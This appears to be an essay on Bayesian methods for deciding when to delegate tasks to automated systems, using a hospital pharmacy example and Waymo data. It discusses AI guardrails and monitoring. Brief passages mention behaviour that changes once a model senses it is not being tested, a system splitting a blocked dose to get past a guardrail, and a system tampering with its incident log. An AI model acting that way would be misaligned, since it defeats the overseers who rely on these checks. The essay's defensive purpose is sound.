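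Waymo didn't pass RAND's test, however, because that test required no deaths. *Data* (2026), a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another vehicle. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one belongs in Waymo's record. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. With a uniform prior, one death gives 79% posterior confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher than the human rate, whereas no deaths would have given just under 95%. Clubic also notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

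Crashes with injuries are far more frequent, and the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a 95% reduction, which implies about three instead of 58. If the human figure is right, three crashes imply with 95% confidence that Waymo's underlying rate is below about 13% of the human rate.

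Most of the remaining doubt concerns that human figure. Clubic reports that Waymo raises human injury crashes by 32% to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that the comparison leaves out motorways and can't adjust for some factors, including the time of day, and that these cities almost never get snow. The record also goes back to 2019, so it combines many versions of the software.

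An independent study supports the general result. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower for the driverless cars. In Austin, however, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

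Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that new cars full of sensors are being compared with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. This objection matters more for deciding whether the self-driving software deserves the credit than for a city choosing between these robotaxis and its existing traffic. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, separately objects that a company's overall totals can play down unusual failures. A system can have a low average accident rate and still have a serious fault in one particular situation.

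### Correlated trials

The formula also assumes that one trial's outcome doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. Trials can be *correlated* if, for example, an error corrupts the software's memory or a storm makes a vehicle fail on several miles in a row. If the 3,000 pharmacy orders came from only 100 patients, and each patient's orders all succeeded or failed together, the clean record would count as 100 trials and give a posterior confidence of 9.6% instead of 95.0%.

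Salako and Zhao describe less extreme cases with a model from 1973 by the statistician Jerome Klotz. It keeps the failure probability p and adds one number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. For p to stay the same on every trial, the chance of a failure after a success has to be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The probability of n successes in a row is therefore

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

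If λ = p, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. Failures cluster when λ is larger than p, and are more spread out than in independent trials when it is smaller.

If its failures are independent, a pharmacy system that fails on 1 order in 500, twice what the threshold allows, has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 orders without a failure. With λ = 0.5 the chance is 4.9%, and with λ = 0.9 it is 55%. The average failure rate is the same in each case, but with λ = 0.9 failures come in runs of about ten. These runs start only a tenth as often as independent failures would occur, so a test is more likely to miss them all. A test of n orders with no failures provides roughly as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent orders with no failures.

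If the hospital knew λ, it could run a longer test. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who doesn't know λ and gives some probability, δ, to the trials being positively correlated. The least favourable prior then puts all of δ on λ = 1 with a failure probability just above the threshold. For the pharmacy, such a system has about a 99.9% chance of succeeding on every order and otherwise fails on every one. A clean record of any length is therefore almost certain, and further clean orders provide no evidence against this possibility.

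The table is for a chief pharmacist who has 90% prior confidence that the system fails on at most 1 order in 10,000 and gives a 1% probability to positive correlation.

| Clean orders | Worst-case confidence, independent orders | Worst-case confidence, 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | practically 100% | 81.8% |
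| 100,000 | practically 100% | 0.4% |

With the 1% doubt, confidence peaks at 98.1% after about 4,400 orders and then falls. An acceptable system that fails once in 10,000 orders should fail about ten times in 100,000, so a clean record that long would be surprising if the outcomes were independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero if the assessor has a continuous prior for p and gives any probability to positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation make practically no difference when the record is clean.

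Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 tests without a failure and a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.000047. With a 0.35% probability of positive correlation, she can claim at 99% confidence only that the failure probability is at most 0.1.

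More clean tests lower confidence only if the assessor's prior evidence is too weak to support failure rates much lower than the target. If the chief pharmacist could also defend a 30% probability that the system fails on no more than 1 order in a million, her confidence after 100,000 clean orders would be 96.5% instead of 0.4%. If the system might have no faults at all, like the simple reactor protection system mentioned earlier, confidence rises towards θ/(θ + (1 − p*)δ) without ever falling, where θ is the prior probability that the system is free of faults. With θ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that limit is 98.9%.

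A few failures can even help build confidence in a system. A system with λ = 1 either always fails or never does, so a record with both successes and failures rules it out. Salako and Zhao find that after a few isolated failures, a long enough run without failure can bring confidence close to certainty, although this may take a very large number of trials. This happens only if the assessor's prior confidence in the system is greater than her probability of positive correlation. Otherwise, worst-case confidence stays at zero.

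After a clean record, the hospital should check whether the test could have found a failure. The orders may all have been easy, or the people marking the results may have missed mistakes. The chief pharmacist can test the marking by planting some dangerous releases in the results and seeing whether her reviewers catch them. She can also draw the orders at random from many patients and restart the software between batches. These steps give her a reason to lower δ, which more clean orders can't do. The Klotz model still can't represent a fault that appears only on certain dates or after an update, because it assumes that the failure probability never changes.

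### A new version or a new place

California's decision to ban Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 shows the limits of a good record. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the state's motor vehicle department cited the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets in California. According to Waymo's description, the 271 million miles were compared with human driving on surface streets, so they provided little evidence about freeway construction zones.

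But evidence from one setting shouldn't always count for nothing in the next. To decide how much it should count, Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown failure probabilities. One is for the old setting, A, and the other for the new setting, B. The settings could be two cities or two versions of the software. The assessor makes two statements:

P(p_A ≤ ε) = θ and P(p_B ≤ p_A) = φ.

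θ is her confidence that the system met its target ε in the old setting, and φ is her confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one. She says nothing else about how the two are related.

The least favourable prior has three points. With probability θ + φ − 1, the system meets its target in both settings. With probability 1 − θ, it is just over the threshold in both. With probability 1 − φ, it is almost perfect in A and just over the threshold in B. Clean miles in A count against the second case but not the third. (If θ + φ is 1 or less, nothing is left for the first case and worst-case confidence is zero.)

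In their example, θ is 0.9 and a vehicle has driven in city A the 69 million clean miles that it needs to match human drivers there with 95% confidence. The distance it must then drive in city B depends on φ:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A (φ) | Further clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last row looks paradoxical. The vehicle had to drive 69 million miles in city A, where the assessor started from scratch. It has to drive more than twice as far in city B, even though the assessor has all the evidence from A and thinks B is probably no worse.

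This is because the two assessments start from different beliefs. In city A, the assessor had 90% confidence that the vehicle met its target. For city B, she has claimed only 80% confidence that it does no worse than in A. Together, these guarantee only 70% confidence that it meets the target in both cities. Without any miles in A, 70% prior confidence would require about 194 million miles in B, so the evidence from A saves only about a tenth of the distance. If she has independent reasons to be 90% confident that the vehicle meets its target in B, she should state them, and 69 million miles in B would then be enough.

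More driving in A can replace driving in B only when φ is high. With φ = 99%, by the same formula, about 93 million clean miles in A would make further miles in B unnecessary. With φ = 80%, no distance in A would be enough, because clean miles there can never raise confidence about B above 78%. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in A lower confidence about B. A vehicle that is unusually safe in A becomes a better explanation for the perfect record, and the assessor has allowed for the possibility that such a vehicle is unsafe in B.

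The hospital can apply this method to the software update it considered earlier, when only the last 1,000 of the 3,000 orders tested the new version. With θ = 0.9 and a target of 1 in 10,000, worst-case confidence is 99.3% if the chief pharmacist is certain that the update did no harm, 96.4% if she is 95% sure, and 93.4% if she is 90% sure. If she ignored the old version and started with 90% confidence in the new one, the last 1,000 orders alone would give 95.7%. The hospital may therefore do better to find evidence about the new version itself, such as a review of what the supplier changed, than to rely on its resemblance to the old one.

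### Testing where failures are likely

A random sample of orders contains mostly easy ones, from which the hospital learns little. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of shortening a road test. They found that several had potential but none could fully replace driving on real roads.

One method is to split a failure into steps. The pharmacy system can only release or hold an order, so a dangerous release requires a dangerous order that the system then lets through:

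p = P(order is dangerous) × P(system releases it | order is dangerous).

Suppose a hospital's archive of 10,000 past orders contains 200 that were dangerous as written. With 97.5% confidence, the true share of dangerous orders is at most about 2.3%. To keep p at or below 0.001, the system can release at most 4.3% of the dangerous orders, and 83 clean tests on dangerous orders are enough to show this with 97.5% confidence. Each claim has a 2.5% error allowance, so together they hold with at least 95% confidence. The hospital therefore needs 83 tests and a search of its archive instead of about 3,000 test orders.

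This works only if the 83 orders are a fair sample of the dangerous orders the system will receive. If most of them contain obvious tenfold overdoses, the test provides little evidence about how the system handles subtle drug interactions. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar problem with automatic braking. A car brakes needlessly only after wrongly predicting a collision. These wrong predictions are more common than needless braking, so engineers can count them instead, but they still have to estimate how often such a prediction leads to braking. Recordings from older vehicles could supply extra data, but the engineers would have to show that the older data are equivalent.

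*Importance sampling* is a more general way to test difficult cases more often than they occur in real use. The tester weights each result by the case's share of real use divided by its share of the test. If chemotherapy makes up 20% of real orders but 80% of test orders, each failure on a chemotherapy order counts as a quarter of a failure, and each failure on another order counts as four. For the same number of tests, this makes the estimated failure rate more precise if the system fails mostly on chemotherapy orders, but less precise if it fails mostly on other orders, because the estimate then depends on a few failures with large weights.

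*Multilevel splitting* helps estimate the probability of a rare event that develops through stages. Suppose a collision requires a near miss, then a late reaction, and then a failed emergency stop, each with a chance of 1 in 100 given the stage before. The overall probability is 1 in a million, so a tester would need millions of ordinary simulated trips to estimate it. With multilevel splitting, the tester saves the simulations that reach each stage and restarts many copies from there. A few thousand runs per stage then give a usable estimate, provided that most collisions pass through the chosen stages.

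Both methods rely on simulation when testers can't safely create dangerous situations on the road. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 500 times its distance on public roads. If the simulator doesn't reproduce a type of failure, such as driving into a badly marked construction zone, testers won't find it by simulating more miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest using failure-free simulation to strengthen the assessor's prior confidence θ, which seems better than counting simulated miles as real ones.

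### Borrowing evidence from related tasks

A *hierarchical model* lets results on one task inform the estimate for another. It assumes that the failure rates for related tasks come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the results together. *HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed such models for evaluating AI systems, particularly when each evaluation has few data points. The imprecise-probability method for language models described earlier also shares evidence between tasks.

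In an invented version of the pharmacy test, the hospital tests ten types of order, with 300 clean orders of each. The chief pharmacist thinks the system is equally likely to be consistent or patchy. A consistent system fails on 1 in 10,000 orders of every type. In a patchy system, each type independently has a 20% chance of a failure rate of 1 in 200, and otherwise has a rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Type of order | Confidence without results from other types | Confidence with results from the other types |
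|---|---|---|
| Tested, 300 clean orders | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| An eleventh type, untested | 90.0% | 96.8% |

The results lower the probability that the system is patchy from 50% to 16%, because a patchy system would probably have failed on at least one of the ten types. This increases confidence in every type, so the untested eleventh type now passes the 95% requirement.

The calculation assumes that, before the test, the chief pharmacist had no reason to expect any type to be worse than another. If the eleventh type is chemotherapy, a clean record on painkillers and antibiotics can't show whether that assumption holds. When every type has a clean record, the data also provide little information about how much the failure rates vary, so the result again depends heavily on the prior. A hierarchical model is most useful when there are enough failures to show how similar the tasks are. If one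 type is known to be more dangerous, the hospital should give it a separate prior and test it directly.

### Extrapolating rare behaviours of language models

A language model may give a harmful answer only once in many thousands of attempts at the same question. Counting harmful answers in a small test would miss this, but the tester can sometimes estimate the probability of a harmful answer even when none appears. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of unwanted behaviour for each of many queries. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this pattern to forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

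For example, suppose the highest probability of the behaviour on any single query is 1 in 100,000 among 100 queries, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in 100 attempts. Every answer in the test might have been harmless, in which case counting failures would have given no warning.

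The forecast assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Someone trying to make the model misbehave breaks the first assumption. A fault with a separate trigger, such as a particular date or a sign that the model is no longer being tested, can break the second. The method is therefore better at predicting behaviour that gradually becomes more likely than behaviour that changes suddenly. The tester also needs either access to the model's output probabilities or enough money to ask each question many times.

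### When to stop testing

Suppose the hospital plans a test of 2,995 orders and sees one failure. Betschinske and colleagues warn that a classical test doesn't allow the hospital to then extend the test to 4,740 orders, even though one failure would have been good enough if the test had been planned at that length. Deciding whether to continue after seeing the results is called *optional stopping*. It gives a system exactly at the threshold a second opportunity to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%. If the hospital would also extend the test to about 6,290 orders after a second failure, the chance becomes 9.4%.

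Many Bayesians see no problem with stopping a test when the results look good. Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that the rule for ending data collection is irrelevant to what the data mean. The likelihood has the same form, p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), whether the hospital fixed n in advance or stopped when it liked the result. The decision to stop depended only on results already in the record, so it multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every p, and that factor cancels in Bayes' theorem.

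Classical and Bayesian tests provide different guarantees. A classical test limits the chance of passing for every unacceptable system, including one that is barely unacceptable. With a Bayesian test, if the prior is correct, at least 95% of the systems that pass with 95% confidence will be acceptable, whatever the stopping rule.

With only two possible failure rates, the Bayesian test also limits the chance of passing a bad system. If the acceptable and unacceptable rates are equally probable at the start, 95% confidence requires evidence that is 19 times as probable under the acceptable rate as under the unacceptable one. A system with the unacceptable rate has at most a 1 in 19 chance of producing such evidence, however long the hospital keeps testing. With a uniform prior over all rates, the limit holds only on average. A system exactly at the threshold will eventually reach 95% confidence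 if the hospital can keep testing indefinitely. The prior treats such a system as extremely rare, but a supplier who tunes its products to only just meet the threshold may produce many of them.

Default priors are a further weakness in the Bayesian position, as de Heide and Grünwald point out in *Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians* (2021). The promise depends on a prior that someone believes, and few people believe a default one. The Jeffreys prior also changes with the stopping rule. It is Beta(0.5, 0.5) if the hospital tests a fixed number of orders, but proportional to p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2) if the hospital tests until it sees a fixed number of failures. An assessor who uses the Jeffreys prior therefore can't claim that the stopping rule makes no difference.

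The hospital can avoid most of the dispute by planning when it will look at the results and what it will do after each look. It can then calculate or simulate how often systems at and just above the threshold would pass. Betschinske and colleagues rate planned sequential testing as ready to use, with moderate threats to its validity. Sequential testing can save a lot of work when a system is clearly bad, since a few early failures are enough to end the test.

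Neither side defends discarding failed tests. In 14 attempts, a supplier whose system is exactly at the threshold has about a 51% chance of at least one clean run of 2,995 orders. If it shows the hospital only that run, the record looks the same as one from a single honest test. The hospital should require the supplier to disclose every attempt, including those on earlier versions. Even if the supplier says it fixed the fault before each new attempt, the failures are still evidence of how well it finds and fixes faults, and the chief pharmacist should consider them when she sets θ for the latest version.

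## After delegation: checking single actions and withdrawing authority

Suppose the hospital delegates the task to the pharmacy system that completed 3,000 test orders without a failure. The 95.0% posterior confidence applies to the system's failure rate over all orders. A single order for an unusual combination of drugs may carry a far higher risk, and the overall rate may rise after the hospital's suppliers or patients change. The hospital can calculate the risk of each order before the system acts on it. It can also keep updating the posterior with results from the wards, so that the chief pharmacist knows when to withdraw some or all of the system's authority.

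### Judging an action by the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that runs each time an agent is about to act. The check keeps a posterior over *theories*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and gives a probability of harm for any action. The behaviours on the hospital's list are simple theories of this kind. The check rejects an action if the probability of harm is above a limit. This is difficult to apply because the theories give different probabilities for the same action, and nobody knows which theory is true.

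Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions of harm amounts to a vote, which the correct member can lose. Using the highest prediction is safe, since the correct member's prediction can't be higher, but one implausible member who always predicts harm could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

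In an invented example, the pharmacy system wants to release two drugs to the same patient, and three theories describe how the drugs interact.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Mild interaction | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Severe interaction | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 0.011, the average probability of harm. If the limit is 0.02, the order passes a check based on the average.

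To find the plausible set, rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The theory in place n belongs to the set if

posterior of theory n ≥ α × (total posterior of theories 1 to n).

The mild theory's share of the running total is 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%, and the severe theory's is 2%. At α = 0.05 the set contains the first two theories, so the cautious value is 0.01 and the system may release the order. This value is slightly below the average because it excludes the severe theory. At α = 0.01 the set also includes the severe theory, so the cautious value rises to 0.5 and the order has to wait for a pharmacist.

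### Why the bound holds

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data and another for data of any kind. The independent-data bound assumes that all observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the theories are distinct, and that the true theory has a positive prior. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate. Let m be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. From some point on,

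P(harm | true theory) ≤ P(harm | theory m).

In the drug example, m is the severe theory, so this rule gives 0.5 and holds the order. The proof shows that the point exists but not when it comes, so a hospital couldn't tell whether it had enough data.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The general bound drops that assumption. Let δ be the chance we will tolerate that the guarantee fails. If

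α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at or below the highest one in the plausible set, for every action at every time.

The proof relies on the fact that data rarely lower the posterior of the theory that generated them by a large factor. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. If the true theory generates the next observation, the expected value of W afterwards is no higher than its current value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a stock ever reaches 1/δ times its starting price is at most δ, since otherwise a buyer could profit on average by waiting for that price. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. When this holds and α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true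 theory always belongs to the plausible set, because the running total can't exceed 1. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough to provide the guarantee. To cover a theory with a prior of 0.02 at δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.001, and the plausible set may then include many other improbable theories that predict harm. With α = 0.05, no theory can have a 95% guarantee, since its prior would have to be greater than 1. The chief pharmacist doesn't know which theory is true, so she has to choose α for the least probable theory that she wants the guarantee to cover.

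Another, weaker bound doesn't use α. It is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by the product of δ and the true theory's prior. For the drug example with δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.4 if that prior was 0.5, but 2 if it was 0.1, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list determined which features paid, and the reward was the number of paying features in the chosen option plus random noise. The agent first treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, then updated their probabilities after each reward. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing high rewards conflicted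 with staying safe. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the check rejected every option.

The comparison included both rules, a check based on the posterior average, and a "cheating" check that knew the true probability of harm. Over 10,000 episodes, the general rule with α near 0 rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and reward low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Allowing more actions earned more reward up to a point, but with a risk limit of 0.1 per action, early explosions eventually reduced the reward. At middling values of α, the general rule performed much like the posterior-average check, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The independent-data rule was about as conservative as the general rule with a low α, although its assumptions didn't hold in this experiment.

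Even the cheating check allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together carry a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on the risk of each action therefore can't replace a limit on the risk of the whole delegation.

A separate run of 10,000 episodes measured how often the general rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. In this run, the agent chose at random, with no rejections or explosions. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The rule did much better than the guarantee at larger values of α, but mainly on actions that weren't very dangerous. When the true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. A hospital that judged a check by how often it erred on the safe side could miss that the check underestimated the risk of the most dangerous orders.

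The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a plain average unless α is small, and then the loss of reward is large. Whether that loss matters depends on who handles the rejected actions. If the check held 5% of the pharmacy's 2,000 daily orders, the pharmacists would have 100 to review. The bandit experiment had no reviewer, so any rejected option was lost.

### Later guardrails

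Later work still compares an action's predicted harm with a limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", built around a Bayesian model of the world, as a guardrail that checks another AI system's proposed actions. It points out that "how probable is harm if X happens?" has no defined answer if the model gives X a probability of zero. The guardrail can therefore also reject questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could result.

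*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures harm relative to doing nothing. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if issuing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. This comparison matters in a hospital, where holding an order can also hurt the patient. If a very ill patient has a 2% chance of harm when the system releases a drug and 1.5% when it doesn't, the release raises the log-odds by 0.29. If the release raises a healthier patient's chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by 3.0. With a log-odds limit of 1, the guardrail would permit the release to the ill patient and block the other. An absolute limit of 1% on the chance of harm would block the release to the ill patient and permit the other. However, the ill patient's risk rises by 0.5 percentage points and the healthier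 patient's by only 0.19, so a hospital that wanted to minimize the number of people harmed might object to the log-odds rule.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent returns control to a trusted mentor when its Bayesian uncertainty indicates that pursuing its goal is risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and that the agent's own policy won't cause any given event with a sufficiently simple description until a mentor has caused it. The second guarantee protects patients only as well as the mentors do, since one mistake by a pharmacist would end it for that kind of event. The agent's prior covers too many hypotheses to use directly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

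A guardrail can also change the behaviour of the system it checks. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that if the proposals come from a fixed source, a developer can calculate the best trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. Once a blocked action affects what the system proposes next, the developer may no longer be able to work out that trade-off from records of the system without the guardrail. For example, a pharmacy system that had a large dose blocked might propose two smaller ones an hour apart, and a check that examines each order separately could pass both. The hospital should therefore test the system and its guardrail together.

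### Counting failures when nobody checks each order

The hospital can treat every delegated order as another trial and continue the beta-binomial update. But it still has to find out which orders were failures, and pharmacists no longer check each one. If nurses notice only half of the dangerous releases, the failure rate estimated from their reports will be half the true rate. Pharmacists can avoid this undercount by auditing a random sample of released orders. At 100 orders a day, they would collect another 3,000 trials in 30 days.

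Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, review *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, which gets more information from a small audit by combining a few true labels with many automatic ones. It calculates a lower bound on the current risk and limits the chance of a false alarm. An alarm means that the risk has probably exceeded the limit, but the absence of an alarm doesn't satisfy the hospital's rule, which requires evidence that the risk is within the limit. After one failure in 3,000 orders, the probability that the pharmacy system exceeds the threshold is only 19.9%, which is too low to demonstrate a breach but about four times the 5% that the 95% rule allows.

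### When corrections hide the system's failures

Records are especially misleading where a person still corrects the system's mistakes. Suppose pharmacists continue to approve orders at weekends and catch 90% of dangerous ones. If the hospital recorded only what reached the wards, a system that fails on 1 order in 500 would appear to fail on 1 in 5,000. Over 3,000 orders, it would have a 55% chance of a clean record, compared with 0.25% if the hospital counted the system's own decisions. With a clean corrected record and a uniform prior, the hospital would calculate 95.0% confidence that the system's failure rate was below the threshold, when it was actually twice the threshold.

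Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. If a system gets a share s of its tasks right and a reviewer fixes a share c of its errors, the corrected success rate is

s + (1 − s) × c.

If the system succeeds on its own at a rate of s = 0.667 and reviewers correct a share c = 0.70 of its failures, the corrected success rate is 0.90, which is 35% higher than the system's own rate. In one of Azevedo's simulations, a policy that used a single success rate, without separating the system's work from the corrections, granted 36% too much authority. The system can also get worse without anyone noticing, as long as reviewers correct the additional failures.

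Azevedo recommends recording each result before and after correction and tracking the ratio of the two success rates. That ratio is a poor warning sign for a very reliable system. For the pharmacy at weekends, the success rates are 99.98% and 99.8%, a ratio of about 1.002, while the failure rates differ by a factor of ten. The hospital should compare failure rates instead, which requires saving the system's proposed decisions before a pharmacist sees them and grading a sample independently. Counting overrides is not enough because, as with disengagements in automated cars, an override does not always correspond to a failure, or a failure to an override.

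A more serious problem arises if the system can alter the record. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and another about when someone records harm. The theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data can't distinguish them. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories very likely stay in the plausible set until the recording fails. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering with the record as harmful, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. For the pharmacy, it is simpler to keep the incident log where the system can't edit it.

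### Regaining confidence after a failure

Suppose the pharmacy system fails for the first time immediately after delegation. Confidence that it meets the risk threshold drops from 95.0% to 80.1%, and the hospital puts pharmacists back in charge of approving releases. The system can keep proposing decisions, which add to its record. With a uniform prior, regaining 95% confidence requires about 4,740 orders in all, so 1,740 more without a failure. At 2,000 orders a day, that takes less than a day.

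The table compares this with conservative Bayesian inference, using the earlier assumptions of 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and a floor of 1 in 100,000.

| Failures so far | Orders needed for 95%, uniform prior | Orders needed for 95%, worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,994 | 830 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 5,400 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 10,100 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 14,700 |

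The assessor's strong prior saves her a lot of testing while the record is clean, but she loses that advantage with the first failure. The worst-case prior then puts acceptable systems at the floor, where a failure is only a hundredth as probable as at the threshold. It takes roughly 4,600 clean orders to offset the failure.

Zhao and colleagues asked how many extra miles a vehicle would have to drive without a death to offset one fatality. They assume that the manufacturer finds no fault to repair, attributes the death to bad luck and keeps its prior. The vehicle discussed earlier needed 69 million miles without a death to match human drivers with 95% confidence. If a death occurred at that point, by their formula it would need about 1.5 billion further miles without another.

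The extra distance at first grows with the length of the clean record, because a longer record supported a stricter claim, which the manufacturer now has to re-establish. For still longer records it falls, eventually approaching 1/ε, where ε is the target fatality rate. With a target of 1.09 × 10^-10 deaths per mile, this limit is about 9.2 billion miles, regardless of the required confidence or the prior confidence in the target.

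A death is p/ε times as probable at the claimed rate p as at the target ε, while n further miles without a death are about e^((p−ε)n) times as probable at ε as at p. The two effects cancel when n = ln(p/ε)/(p − ε). A very long record supports a claim p very close to ε, and n is then almost exactly at its limit of 1/ε, the average number of miles between deaths for a vehicle that just meets its target.

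These calculations apply only if the failure happened by chance. If an investigation finds that the pharmacy system misreads one brand of infusion pump, the next 1,740 orders will provide little evidence about that fault unless some of them involve that brand. The hospital should keep orders involving that brand with its pharmacists until the supplier has repaired the system, and then treat the repaired system as a new version.

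### When the failure rate drifts

A long clean record makes the hospital slow to notice a rise in the failure rate. Suppose the system has handled 100,000 orders without a failure when an update raises its failure rate to 1 in 100. If the hospital adds the new results to the old ones and assumes a constant rate, its confidence that the system meets the risk threshold stays above 95% until about 90 dangerous releases have occurred. At 2,000 orders a day, this takes four or five days, even if the hospital detects every failure.

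One remedy is to count only recent orders. With a window of 5,000 orders and a uniform prior, one failure leaves 96.0% confidence and two leave 87.5%, so the second failure would end the delegation. At the new failure rate, that second failure would come after about 200 orders on average. But a good system that fails on 1 order in 10,000 has a 9% chance of two or more failures in any given window. Over twelve separate windows, or about a month, it has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. The window can't be much shorter. With only the last 2,000 orders, even zero failures would give just 86.5% confidence, so the hospital could never keep the system in use.

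The hospital could instead gradually reduce the weight of old results. In Azevedo's model, this forgetting keeps pulling the estimate towards the prior, however long the system runs. For example, if new evidence arrives five times as fast as old evidence fades, the estimate for a system with a true success rate of 0.80 settles at 0.75 with a prior value of 0.5, and at 0.667 with a prior value of 0.

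Azevedo also estimates how long a system can operate before someone has to intervene. The margin is the achievable quality minus the required quality and an allowance for complexity. Dividing this margin by the rate at which quality declines gives the expected time. For a reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items, the margin is 0.064 and quality declines by 0.012 per unit of time, so the estimate is 5.3 units. For the pharmacy, a failure rate that started at 1 in 10,000 and rose by another 1 in 10,000 every month would reach the threshold after nine months.

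An average time is a poor deadline for an inspection because random variation will often take the system below the required quality sooner. The formula also overestimated the times in Azevedo's simulations by about 20%. Those simulations used the same assumptions as the theory, and Azevedo states that the validation is synthetic and not a study of production systems.

### Narrowing the authority

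The hospital can withdraw the system's authority over one category of orders and leave the rest delegated. Suppose the record contains 20,000 orders, of which 4,000 were for chemotherapy, and the only failure was a chemotherapy order. Confidence that the overall failure rate is below the threshold is still practically 100%. If chemotherapy has its own uniform prior, however, the failure lowers confidence that its rate is below the threshold from 98.2% to 90.9%. The hospital can then return chemotherapy orders to the pharmacists. It should define the categories before delegation, because every failed order belongs to some small group that looks dangerous afterwards.

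The chief pharmacist should also write the withdrawal rule in advance. If she requires 95% confidence at all times, a single failure ends the delegation only if it occurs in the first 1,740 orders. A good system that fails on 1 order in 10,000 has a 16% chance of failing in that period. She could avoid most of these interruptions by testing 4,740 orders before delegating, or by setting a lower confidence level for withdrawal than for approval. The second option puts patients at risk if the failure happened because the system is unsafe rather than by chance.

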